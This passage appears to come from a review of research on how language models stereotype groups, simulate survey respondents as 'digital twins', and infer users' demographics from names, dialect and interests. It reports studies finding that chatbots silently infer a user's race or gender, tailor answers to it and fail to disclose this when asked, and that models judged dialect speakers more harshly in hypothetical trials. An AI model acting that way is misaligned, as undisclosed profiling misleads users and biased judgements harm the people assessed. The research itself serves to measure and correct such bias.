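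Bang and colleagues instead gave each simulated person lasting quirks, such as being somewhat more liberal on taxes than others with similar politics. They then adjusted the totals to match real results for each party. Among methods that gave equally stable answers, this one best reproduced the correlations for both open models on all three surveys. The quirks make the simulated population more realistic, but because they are random, they reveal nothing about a particular respondent.

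### Overweighting what sets a group apart

People exaggerate group differences too, and economists have proposed a theory of how. Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, start from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's idea that people judge groups by their representative features. A trait is representative of a group if it is much more common there than in a comparison group:

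representativeness = share of the group with the trait ÷ share of the comparison group with the trait

In the theory, representative traits come to mind first, so people overestimate how common they are. For example, many Americans think of Florida's residents as elderly. The over-65s are the age group in which Florida differs most from the rest of the country, but they make up only about 17 per cent of its residents, and far more are between 19 and 44.

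The stereotype contains what Bordalo and colleagues call a "kernel of truth", since Florida does have more old people. Their theory differs from those of Phelps and Arrow, in which a rational employer who knew the true shares would use them correctly. In their theory, beliefs about a group also depend on the group it is compared with. In a laboratory experiment, changing only the comparison group shifted people's estimates for the other group.

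For rare traits, the theory makes the opposite prediction to a rule of always giving the most common answer. About 10 per cent of Irish people have red hair, compared with fewer than 2 per cent of people worldwide, so red hair is at least five times as common among the Irish. A program that always gave the most common answer would describe no Irish person as red-haired. Someone who weighted each hair colour by its representativeness would estimate that about 38 per cent of Irish people have red hair.

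Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, applied the theory to models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. They used this formula for a belief about a group's average position:

believed average = (1 + γ) × group's true average − γ × other group's true average

If γ is zero, the belief is accurate. Suppose the average Republican is at 5 on a seven-point scale and the average Democrat is at 3. With a γ of 0.5, the believed averages are 6 and 2, which doubles the gap. The researchers asked the models to place each party on scales for issues such as health insurance, then compared the results with where the parties' supporters had placed themselves. The models exaggerated the differences more than human respondents did. Some of the apparent exaggeration may arise because the questions asked about the parties, whose official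 positions can be more extreme than their average supporter's. This affects the comparison between models and people less, because both answered the same question. Warning the models about the exaggeration reduced it but did not eliminate it.

A study of invented people gives a clearer sign that models sometimes produce a representative answer instead of the most common one. Wang, Brignac and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models*, asked four models to write profiles that included a religion. When the prompt described the person as Asian, the person was Buddhist in 98 per cent of GPT-4o mini's profiles and 94 per cent of Llama-3.1-70B's. Buddhists are a minority both in Asia and among Asian Americans, so these profiles reflect neither the group average nor the most common answer. But a general tendency to produce unusual characters could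 explain some of the results, because models sometimes avoided common answers even when the prompt didn't specify race. In that case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet described everyone as gay or bisexual.

For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) collected about 650,000 stories from 23 models in ten languages. Each prompt specified one trait of the main character, and the researchers looked for other traits that appeared at least twice as often with it as in the stories overall. All 23 models linked non-binary characters with the arts and creative industries, and 12 linked Jewish characters with finance. The researchers didn't compare the stories with population figures, so a pairing could exaggerate a real difference, reflect one accurately or be wholly false. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes tended to reduce the number of these pairings, but asking for diverse and inclusive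 characters did not.

Other work finds that models exaggerate differences in how people live and how others regard them. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026), three models overestimated Democratic voters' contact with Democrats and underestimated Republican voters' contact with Democrats. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues compared five open models with 193 human raters. The models rated marginalised groups more negatively than people did, and privileged groups more positively. However, people may hide negative opinions from researchers, so the models could have been exaggerating prejudice or repeating what people write when no researcher is watching.

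### Exaggerated disease demographics

Confusing a representative patient with a common one can affect a diagnosis. Suppose a disease is three times as common among Black people as among everyone else, and Black people make up 13 per cent of the population (these numbers are invented). Then only about 31 per cent of patients with the disease are Black. A model that always describes the patient as Black exaggerates the difference in risk, and a doctor trained on such cases might be slow to recognise the disease in the other 69 per cent.

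*Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases in health care* (Zack, Lehman and colleagues, 2024) reports errors of this kind. The researchers asked GPT-4 to invent patients with particular diseases and compared the patients' race and sex with how common each disease is in each group. The invented cases often exaggerated the real differences. The model's lists of possible diagnoses for patients who differed only in race or gender also tended to follow stereotypes.

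GPT-4 is now an old model, but newer models can still give group information too much weight in medical decisions. In Wu and Xiao's triage task, group information affected the models' choices even when it didn't predict risk. The task used simulated patients, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur in hospitals.

### Errors that reverse or blur a difference

Overweighting a real difference can't explain cases where a model gets the direction of the difference wrong. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) used a 2022 survey that scored loneliness from 3 to 9. In France, Italy, Poland and Sweden, adults aged 18 to 34 were lonelier on average than those aged 65 or over, by 0.9 to 1.3 points. The researchers asked three models to answer as a person from a given country and age group.

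Mistral Small 4 wrongly estimated that older people were lonelier than young people in France, Italy and Poland, by 0.9 to 1.4 points. GPT-5.6 Terra made the same error in Italy and Poland, by 0.65 and 0.39 points. Both models were fairly accurate about young people but greatly overestimated older people's loneliness. This fits the popular image of old age as lonely, although the study didn't test what caused the error. DeepSeek V4 Flash correctly identified the lonelier age group in all four countries but underestimated loneliness in both groups.

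Mistral and Terra both came closer to the true age gap in every country when asked for the whole group's distribution of scores. Terra then put older people 0.95 points below the young in France, where the survey gap was 1.00, and 0.85 points below in Italy, where it was 0.89. It had got the direction of the Italian gap wrong when answering as one person at a time. Mistral's error shrank by 1 to 1.5 points in France, Italy and Poland, but it had started further from the truth, and its new estimates of the gap were all close to zero.

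Models can also make groups look less uniform than they are. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026), a model underestimated how similar political opinions were within racial groups, and the error was larger for White respondents. Models therefore often overstate uniformity within groups, but not always, and the direction of a model's error on one question cannot safely be used to correct its answers to another.

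## Whether more information about the person corrects the prediction

The standard remedy for statistical discrimination is better evidence about the individual, such as the test score that made the employer's estimates more accurate. A user of a generative model can try the same by adding facts about the person to the prompt. Whether this works depends on how much those facts reveal about the answer and how well the model uses them.

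### Twins built from 500 answers

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, report that the digital twins' answers had an average correlation of about 0.20 with people's. For each person, all of them Americans, GPT-4.1 received all their earlier answers about their background, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences, which came to about 128,000 characters of text. The new questions came from 19 studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects such as sharing news, luxury goods and hiring algorithms. Scimex's news release on the research, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, gives the number of participants as 1,784.

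The researchers measured accuracy as 1 minus the average distance between a twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They calculated the correlation across people separately for each outcome, so it measures how well the twins predict which people give higher answers than others. They then repeated the simulations with less information.

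| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |

A model with no information about anyone could still have a correlation above zero, probably because participants in many of the studies saw different versions of a question, and each twin was given the same version as the person it represented.

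Compared with demographics alone, the 500 answers raised the correlation by about a third but did not significantly change accuracy. An invented example shows how this can happen. Two women with the same demographics answer 3 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. A model given only their demographics predicts 4 for both, so it misses each by one point. Given their earlier answers too, it predicts 4 and 6, which distinguishes the women but is one point too high for each.

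The study's question about feeling a lack of control showed a similar pattern. The correlation rose from 0.105 with demographics to 0.555 with all the data, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. Across all outcomes, the twins' average answer was about 0.35 standard deviations from the human average, and the extra information didn't reduce this error. Peng and colleagues note that a survey of about ten people would estimate the average roughly as well.

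Even if the average were correct, such weak correlations could hardly improve accuracy. The typical error of a calibrated guess is √(1 − *r*²) times the standard deviation of people's answers, where *r* is the correlation. Raising the correlation from 0.15 to 0.20 lowers this factor from 0.989 to 0.980, which reduces the typical error by less than 1 per cent.

The earlier answers may limit the predictions more than the model does. A person's personality scores and past choices may reveal little about whether they would share a particular article. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same 500 answers, together with other participants' responses to the new questions. It needed responses from about 180 participants to match the twins' correlation, and even with 650 its correlation stayed below 0.29. GPT-4.1 did quite well by comparison, since it had seen no responses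 to the new questions.

### Too uniform and too varied at once

The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, which makes them too uniform to stand in for a population. But with a correlation this weak, calibrated predictions would have only a fifth of the human spread. Twins with, say, 70 per cent of the human spread are therefore also much too varied as predictions.

Data from Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, show both faults in the same answers, which varied less than people's but more than their accuracy justified. Suchecki and Florès gave two models profiles of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries, including each person's country and personal values. The models then answered 15 attitude questions. The correlation with the matching people's answers was 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini,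 so calibrated guesses would have had 28 and 26 per cent of the human spread. The published variances imply that the models' answers had about 94 and 80 per cent, more than three times as much.

The study also provides better evidence of over-determination than the stereotyping index, on which even a perfect guesser can score highly. Suchecki and Florès measured the variance that the profile produces in the answers and divided it by the total variance of people's answers. The result was 0.19 for people, and a perfect guesser would also score 0.19. Gemini scored 0.62 and GPT-5-mini scored 0.47, so both models predicted far larger differences between people with different profiles than really exist.

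Peng and colleagues looked for stereotyping by comparing the twins with simulations that used only demographics. The twins' answers differed from the simulations' by 13 per cent of the scale on average, and from those of the people they represented by 25 per cent. The researchers take this as a sign that the twins relied too heavily on demographics, but an ideal guesser would show the same pattern, because weakly informative facts shouldn't move a guess far. If calibrated guesses had a correlation with people's real answers of 0.15 when based on demographics alone and 0.20 when based on everything, the extra information would typically move a guess by about 0.13 standard deviations of the human answers, and the new guess would still miss the person's answer by 0.98.

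### Interviews

Predictions are better when the information about the person is closer to the question. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked for their life stories and their views on social issues, and followed up on their answers. The transcripts record what real people said about themselves, unlike the conversations that GPT-5 invented from demographic profiles.

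In the latest version of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 used this material to answer 150 General Social Survey questions as each participant would. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the participant's own.

| Basis of the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
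| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting from demographics worked barely better than giving everybody the most common answer. The interview and survey answers together closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of the demographic predictions and the consistency with which people repeated their own answers. They also raised the spread of the simulated answers from 70 to 87 per cent of the spread in people's real answers.

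Park and colleagues also repeated some of the Columbia team's tests. Simulations based on demographics agreed with a generic simulation of no particular person 75 per cent of the time, and with the person they represented 61 per cent of the time. Simulations based on interviews and survey answers agreed with the generic simulation 64 per cent of the time and with the person 73 per cent of the time. A model can agree more with the person than with the generic simulation only if it has learned a good deal about that person. The opposite result proves little, because a good guesser with weak evidence would produce it too.

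Peng and colleagues had criticised an earlier version of the study for relying on existing surveys and experiments, which may have been in the model's training data. The training data probably did include general patterns of opinion from the General Social Survey, although it could not have included the participants' own answers. Peng's team also pointed out that Park's team had calculated correlations across questions for each person, which, like the value alignment score, can be high even if a model can't tell people apart. This may explain why simulations based on demographics had a correlation of 0.73 with people's scores on five personality traits, even though their average error was no smaller than if every prediction had been the sample's mean. The average error is a better guide here, and it fell from 0.65 to 0.47 points on a five-point scale when the simulations used the interview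 and survey data.

Another possible objection is that the interviews included some of the answers. The researchers removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answer to about one in ten of the remaining questions and some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. This is legitimate, because the method is meant to use what people have said about themselves, but it suggests that the gain would be smaller on subjects that never came up.

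Results from five economic games fit that suggestion. Participants made choices for real payments, such as how much money to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 when it had participants' demographics and 0.29 when it had their two-hour interviews and survey answers. Predicting each game's average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, so the interviews did not help the model predict these choices.

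Three of the researchers cofounded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and others hold an interest in such companies. The original data collection and analysis predate the companies, but the revisions do not.

Other studies also suggest that the relevance of the information matters more than the amount. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80 per cent of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, had models answer personality questionnaires as if they were particular real people. Models given only the facts most relevant to personality did nearly as well as models given everything known about the person, and models given only demographics did worse.

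Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, built twins of 500 Germans from a long-running household survey and tested them on 183 questions they had held back. The twins' best correlation was 0.59, three times the Columbia figure, but their best accuracy, 0.788, was only slightly higher than Columbia's. More data helped less once the twins had the most informative three-quarters of the available items. The test questions came from the same survey as the twins' information, which probably made them easier to predict than the outcomes of new experiments. The studies also used different models, so the relevance of the information may not explain the whole difference.

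### Predicting what a patient would want

Doctors and relatives face the same prediction problem when a patient is unconscious or too ill to decide about treatment. They usually try to choose what the patient would have chosen, but Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found in a 2006 review that relatives predicted patients' choices correctly only 68 per cent of the time.

In *Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Patients* (2014), the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed surveying many people about the treatments they would want, then using the answers of similar people to predict what a particular patient would choose.

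Suppose 70 of 100 patients with the same profile would refuse long-term ventilation and 30 would accept it (these numbers are invented). A predictor given only the profile predicts refusal for all 100. It is right 70 per cent of the time, slightly more often than relatives are, but it is wrong about all 30 patients who would accept ventilation. If relatives judged both kinds of patient equally well, they would be correct for 20 of those 30.

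In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed a version based on the individual, which would train a language model on material such as the patient's own emails and social media posts. In the example, a personal model might be right about 60 of the 70 patients who would refuse and 18 of the 30 who would accept. Overall accuracy would rise only from 70 to 78 per cent, because 18 patients would get a correct prediction instead of a wrong one, but 10 would get a wrong prediction instead of a correct one.

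The interview study gives some reason for optimism, since people's own words improved predictions of their attitudes. The economic games give reason for doubt, because a decision about ventilation may depend on circumstances the person has never written about. If a patient's emails are mostly about work and holidays, the best estimate will stay close to the average for similar patients, for the same reason that the employer gave little weight to an unreliable test. Accuracy may also differ between social groups. Peng and colleagues found that their twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes.

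Trust in the health care system could affect such a choice, and one test found that twins misrepresent it. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins*, used summaries of the Columbia panel's data to build 500 twins, then gave them a ten-item questionnaire about distrust. The twins' answers varied less on all ten items than those of 400 Philadelphia jurors from a study published in 2004. The twins' distrust averaged 1.4 on a five-point scale when the item was about whether they receive high-quality care, compared with 2.6 for the jurors. The jurors were not the people the twins were modeled on, so the comparison can't show how often a twin misrepresented its own human. Still, a predictor with the same tendency would probably be wrong about the most distrustful patients.

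Researchers could test this directly by asking people who can still speak for themselves which treatments they would want, then comparing their answers with the model's predictions. They should report accuracy separately for people who disagree with most similar patients, because a model could be more accurate than relatives on average and still be wrong about everyone with unusual wishes.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

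Fine-tuning on real survey answers can restore the variety of a group's answers, as the experiment with about 3,000 examples showed, but it can't supply missing facts about an individual. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the same questions it would have to predict. Given each person's interview and survey answers, the fine-tuned model was right 75.2 per cent of the time, up from 69.0 per cent before fine-tuning. Given only demographics, it was right 62.2 per cent of the time, not much better than the 59.3 per cent from always guessing the most common answer.

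The method also requires collecting survey answers first. With those answers, a conventional statistical model may predict nearly as well. One that used demographics and participants' other survey answers was right 72.6 per cent of the time.

In the economic games, the fine-tuned models had the lowest errors, at 0.24 and 0.25, but they predicted the same answer for nearly everyone. Those predictions would be useless for simulating how people's behavior differs.

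Training on other questions has improved predictions about individuals less. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the panel's earlier answers, but not on its answers to the 19 new studies, and the resulting twins did not perform significantly better than those of the ordinary GPT-4.1. They also tried Centaur, a Llama model fine-tuned on 10 million choices from psychology experiments, which was more accurate than the original Llama but less accurate than GPT-4.1. They suggest this may be partly because Centaur had learned to answer single questions but not to use a description of a person.

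Results are better for groups than for individuals. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe work by Kolluri and colleagues, who fine-tuned two small models on 2.9 million responses from 210 social science experiments. On unseen experiments, the models' distributions of answers matched people's 12 to 13 per cent better than GPT-4o's did.

### Correcting with a small human sample

A simpler remedy is to leave the model unchanged and measure its average error. Suppose the health authority in the opening example uses a model to predict how satisfied 10,000 patients are on a scale from 1 to 5, and the predictions average 3.8. It then surveys 200 other patients, whose real answers average 3.2. The model predicted an average of 3.9 for them, which is 0.7 too high, so the corrected estimate for the population is 3.8 − 0.7, or 3.1.

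Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, use a version that can give the model less than full weight:

corrected average = λ × average prediction + average of (real answer − λ × prediction) among the people surveyed

The formula gives 3.1 when λ is 1, as above, and 3.2, the survey average, when λ is 0, because it then does not use the model. If the 200 patients are a random sample of the same population, the correction removes the model's average error at any fixed λ, even if the model is badly biased.

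How much precision the model adds depends on its correlation with people's answers. At best, it reduces the variance of the estimate by

*r*² ÷ (1 + number surveyed/number of extra predictions)

The health authority's 200 patients would be equivalent to about 208 patients if the correlation were 0.20, and to about 304 if it were 0.59, as with the German twins.

Too much variation in the predictions makes the estimate worse. If the predictions had a correlation of 0.20 with real answers and 70 per cent of the human spread, giving them full weight would make the variance of the estimate about a fifth higher than with the survey alone. The best weight, λ, would be a little under 0.3. It would reduce the spread of the predictions from 70 to about 20 per cent of the human figure, as the rule for calibrated guesses requires.

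Wang, Hunt and colleagues applied the method to twins from the Columbia panel in 12 experiments that each compared two conditions. The relevant measure is how well a twin predicts which people in the same condition give unusually high or low answers. At the median correlation of 0.028, adding twins to a study of 200 people helps less than adding one more person. In an experiment on how the framing of a choice affects decisions, the twins reproduced the average effect fairly well, at 0.94 standard deviations compared with 0.76 for people, but their correlation with individuals was 0.003. To replace a tenth of the human participants, the twins would have needed a correlation of at least 0.32, and the highest in any of the 12 experiments was 0.26.

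The correction also does little to help predict a particular person's answers. Subtracting 0.7 from every patient's predicted satisfaction leaves the patients in the same order. Zhang and Ma similarly found that correcting the average error on each item of personality questionnaires largely removed the differences in average scores but hardly changed how well the model distinguished one person from another. Forcing the model's answers to have the same distribution as people's made the correlations worse.

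If the model's error differs between groups, a single correction for the whole population will leave some groups' averages wrong. The analyst then has to survey enough people in each group, which is hardest for the small groups that models may have the least information about.

Correcting the answers to each question separately can still leave some real people with no one like them in the simulated population. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, treated each person's answers to 100 questions as a single point and measured how far real people were from the nearest simulated person. They divided this distance by the distance from real people to the nearest other real person, using the people who were hardest to match. A ratio of 1 means the simulation covers the population as well as another human sample would.

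On the American part of the World Values Survey, six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28, where lower is better. After the researchers adjusted the models' answers to match the human distribution on every question, the scores improved to between 1.13 and 1.15. A simple statistical model trained on how real answers to pairs of questions are related scored 1.04.

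## How chatbots infer a user's group and adjust their answers

A chatbot can treat someone as a member of a group even if nobody has told it the person's demographics. A first name often suggests a gender and sometimes an ethnicity. Dialect, hobbies, favourite foods and the name of a neighbourhood can also suggest a group. Some chatbots keep notes on earlier conversations that contain such cues. Researchers call it implicit personalisation when a model infers a user's group from these cues and adjusts its answers to fit.

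The process has two steps. The model links a cue with a group, then links the group with a certain kind of answer. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are over 60, but 80 per cent of those who mention knitting are. Suppose also that 60 per cent of older users and 40 per cent of younger ones prefer a short answer to a detailed one (all these numbers are invented). If knitting reveals nothing else about this preference, the share of knitters who prefer a short answer is

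0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

Half of all users prefer short answers. If a user mentions knitting, the model should raise its estimate that they want a short answer from 50 to 56 per cent. If they say they are over 60, it should raise the estimate to 60 per cent. A model that treats every knitter as over 60 therefore raises its estimate too far. If it then gives everyone the length most of the group prefers, every knitter gets a short answer, including the 44 per cent who wanted detail.

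To isolate how a chatbot infers a user's group and adjusts its answers, researchers change one cue and keep everything else the same. They can study the inference alone by asking the model which group the user belongs to, or by looking for signs of the group in the model's internal activity. Comparing the model's answers tests the inference and the adjustment together.

### Guessing a background from a résumé

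*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested the first step, inferring a person's group, on résumés. Some public employers remove names and nationalities from applications to hide applicants' backgrounds. Earlier research had found that models could still infer ethnicity, mainly from the languages an applicant listed. Chen and Xiao therefore listed English as the only language on every résumé.

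Researchers wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, which differed only in a section on topics such as community involvement and interests. One version had no cue about the person's background, and the others suggested an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background through explicit, moderate or subtle cues. The researchers then asked nine open models to name the person's background or answer that they could not determine it.

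The models named the intended background in about 76 per cent of cases. They always did so when the cues were explicit, so the average depends on how many résumés contain explicit cues. With subtle cues, the rate ranged from 8.6 per cent for one model to 69 per cent for another, but the models still tended to name a group instead of abstaining. The lowest rate is below the 20 per cent expected from choosing at random among the five backgrounds, and if that model seldom abstained, most of its guesses were wrong.

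An answer counts as correct in this test if it matches the background the researchers meant to suggest. A real applicant who volunteers at a Vietnamese community centre may not be Vietnamese, so the models could be less accurate about real people. The experiment shows that ordinary sentences still contain plenty of cues after names and languages are removed. Employers could delete those sentences too, but they would lose evidence about the applicant. Models don't always adjust their answers after inferring a group, since the inferred background made no detectable difference to their screening scores.

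### Stereotyped interests in conversation

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, studied how chatbots infer a user's group and adjust their answers in conversations. They used templates to build 14,000 conversations with three open models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. The simulated user opened with a greeting, which sometimes stated a demographic group, and then asked for advice in six more messages about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some conversations mentioned neutral things, such as bread, and others things that people associate with a group, such as miso soup. The study covered 13 groups defined by age, gender, race or socio-economic status.

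The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the user's group from the numbers inside a model as it processes the conversation. They also asked the models directly ("What is my race?") and indirectly, through requests that depend on the user's background.

When the user hadn't stated a race, the probe for Gemma classified the user as Asian in 98.8 per cent of conversations with stereotypically Asian content, compared with 7.4 per cent of neutral ones. For Llama, the figures were 24.6 per cent and zero. When asked directly, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2 per cent of their answers. But when a user who had mentioned stereotypically Asian things asked Llama for a story about a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

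That request more or less requires the model to guess, unless it asks a question or keeps the story vague. The simulated users also mentioned one stereotyped thing after another, which few real people do. The results therefore show that stereotyped interests can change what a model infers about the user, but they probably overstate the size of this effect in ordinary conversation.

Stating one's group helped, but did not always prevent the model from inferring the wrong one. In one example, a man told Gemma that he was male and then discussed hobbies such as clothing design, and the model began treating him as a woman. When users' interests clashed with the gender they had stated, Gemma mentioned the wrong gender in 8 to 26 per cent more of its answers to indirect questions. The probe for Llama indicated the wrong gender up to 38.6 per cent of the time, but Llama's answers did not consistently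 mention the wrong gender more often.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried to correct the models by changing their internal activity. They multiplied the probe's weights for a chosen group by a constant and added the result to the numbers in several of the model's layers. When they steered a model towards the group the user had stated, that group became the most likely one in more than 77 per cent of conversations and, for many groups, in all conversations. The models also mentioned the stated group more often in their answers. If the constant was too large, the answer consisted only of the group's name.

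Steering worked poorly for users who hadn't stated a group. When the researchers steered the models towards "no information", the models' answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. One possible reason is that the probe had been trained to recognize "no information" only from short greetings, which the model may represent quite differently from a long conversation about food and hobbies. So the method can replace a wrong group with the right one, but it can't yet stop a model from inferring a group.

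### Dialect

The best-known evidence on dialect comes from models that are now outdated. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They adapted the matched guise technique, in which listeners judge recordings of the same content in different dialects. They had the models describe the writers of tweets in African American English, such as one beginning "I be so happy when I wake up", or in standard American English ("I am so happy when I wake up"). In one set of tests, the two versions had the same meaning. No prompt mentioned race.

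GPT-4 associated African American English with words such as "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". When it was asked explicitly about African Americans, its strongest associations were all positive, including "intelligent" and "ambitious". GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback, had more favourable associations with African Americans than GPT-3 did, but its associations with the dialect were not significantly more favourable.

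In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was one text by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who used standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7 per cent of cases with African American English and 22.8 per cent of cases with standard English. No court decides cases this way, so the figures don't predict real sentences. But a defendant's dialect is not evidence of guilt, so it should have made no difference.

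These tests relate a cue to a judgement but don't measure which group the model infers from the cue. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) measured the link between cue and group for Dutch street language, which borrows words from languages such as Sranan and Papiamento. The models associated its words with people who have a migration background, as Dutch participants did, and the association was stronger in larger and newer models.

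*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026), an update, suggests that bias depends partly on how users put the question. Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rated the same matched tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and politeness. The models generally rated the standard English version more favourably, and the gap usually grew when they saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by about half. An employer who asks a model to compare two candidates may therefore get more biased judgements than one who asks about each candidate separately.

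Some of the largest gaps were in ratings of articulation and sophistication. Because the models rated the tweets rather than the people who wrote them, part of these gaps may reflect how formal the writing looked.

Kondapally and colleagues also report that naming the dialect makes the bias worse, which differs from what Hofmann and colleagues found. The two findings do not directly contradict each other, because Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans, while the newer study labelled the dialect of a tweet. A model may have learned to describe a group favourably while remaining biased against its dialect. The label also increased bias mainly in side-by-side comparisons. When DeepSeek-V3 and Llama rated tweets separately, the label reduced the effect sizes.

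The researchers fine-tuned Llama to give both versions of a tweet the score it had given the standard English version. This narrowed the gap for half of the twelve traits, but in side-by-side comparisons it widened the gap for eight.

A small shift in a model's word probabilities should be compared with the shifts caused by irrelevant changes before it is counted as prejudice. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open models on judgements about tenants, neighbours and roommates. On average, African American English made negative adjectives about 17 per cent more probable than standard American English, and Nigerian Pidgin made them about 13 per cent more probable. But changing a trivial detail, such as whether the person likes red or blue, shifted the probabilities nearly as much. Nigerian Pidgin also made both "loud" and "quiet"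 about 40 per cent more probable as descriptions of a roommate, which is inconsistent with a single stereotype.

The pattern across adjectives is better evidence. The models gave "foreign" more than twice the probability when the neighbour used Nigerian Pidgin. Negative adjectives were less probable for formal Nigerian English than for standard American English, so the models did not respond negatively to everything that sounded Nigerian.

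### Names and OpenAI's own tests

Providers can test how names affect answers on a much larger scale because they have access to users' real conversations. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI's researchers replayed users' opening messages with different names and had a language model check the answers for harmful stereotypes. The study covered six of the company's models and millions of interactions. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that gender bias was highest for GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 2 per cent in storytelling, and generally lower for newer models. Ethnic bias appeared in 0.1 to 1 per cent of responses. The results also suggested that ChatGPT's memory feature could increase gender bias.

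These rates are low, but they cover only harmful stereotypes that appear when the name changes. An answer that was merely less detailed for women might not count. OpenAI acknowledges that information other than names probably affects fairness too, and that the study focused on English and names common in the United States.

OpenAI still uses a version of the test. In its 2026 safety report on GPT-5.6, it describes more than 600 difficult conversations in which the user has a typically male or female name, such as Brian or Ashley. GPT-4o rates the differences between the answers. OpenAI then divides the result by ten to estimate the bias in normal use, because it considers the chosen prompts about ten times as difficult as typical ones.

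The test uses prompts chosen because they had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini. Another model could be just as biased overall but on different prompts, so this test would make it look less biased than GPT-4o mini. A falling score is therefore weaker evidence of progress than the same fall on a fresh sample of conversations.

### Useful adjustments and unwanted guesses

Some adjustments based on an inferred group are deliberate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes stricter limits on subjects such as sexual content and eating disorders for users "known or predicted to be under 18". Acting on an uncertain guess is easier to defend here because mistaking a child for an adult may expose the child to something harmful, while mistaking an adult for a teenager leads to an overly cautious answer. Guessing a user's gender to recommend a hobby has no comparable benefit.

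A chatbot can often respond to a cue from the user without inferring the user's group. Someone who likes miso soup may also like other Japanese dishes, whatever their ethnicity. Someone who writes in African American English probably wants a chatbot to continue their message in the same dialect, which it can do without guessing their race. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) finds that six models tended to prefer standard English continuations instead. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

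Adjusting answers to a user's group is less welcome in advice on where to live or study. Neplenbroek and colleagues cite a study by Anjali Kantharuban and colleagues in which chatbots' recommendations of colleges and neighbourhoods depended on the user's inferred race. Compared with those for white users, the recommendations for Black users were a worse match for where they actually live and study. A better match would not necessarily mean better advice, because someone may want to attend a college that few people from their group have attended. If a user's background matters to the answer, the chatbot can ask the user about it.

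### Seeing and correcting the guess

Kantharuban and colleagues also found that models don't disclose this kind of personalisation when asked, so users can't rely on asking a chatbot whether it has guessed their group.

Stored memories are easier to inspect than a model's internal activity, but users control them less than providers suggest. *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), describes a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 people. ChatGPT had created 96 per cent of them without the user explicitly asking it to, and 28 per cent contained information that European privacy law treats as sensitive. CJR also reports that Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology found in 2025 that chatbots sometimes brought back memories users had deleted. Even if deletion were reliable, a model could still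 make the same guess again from the next conversation.

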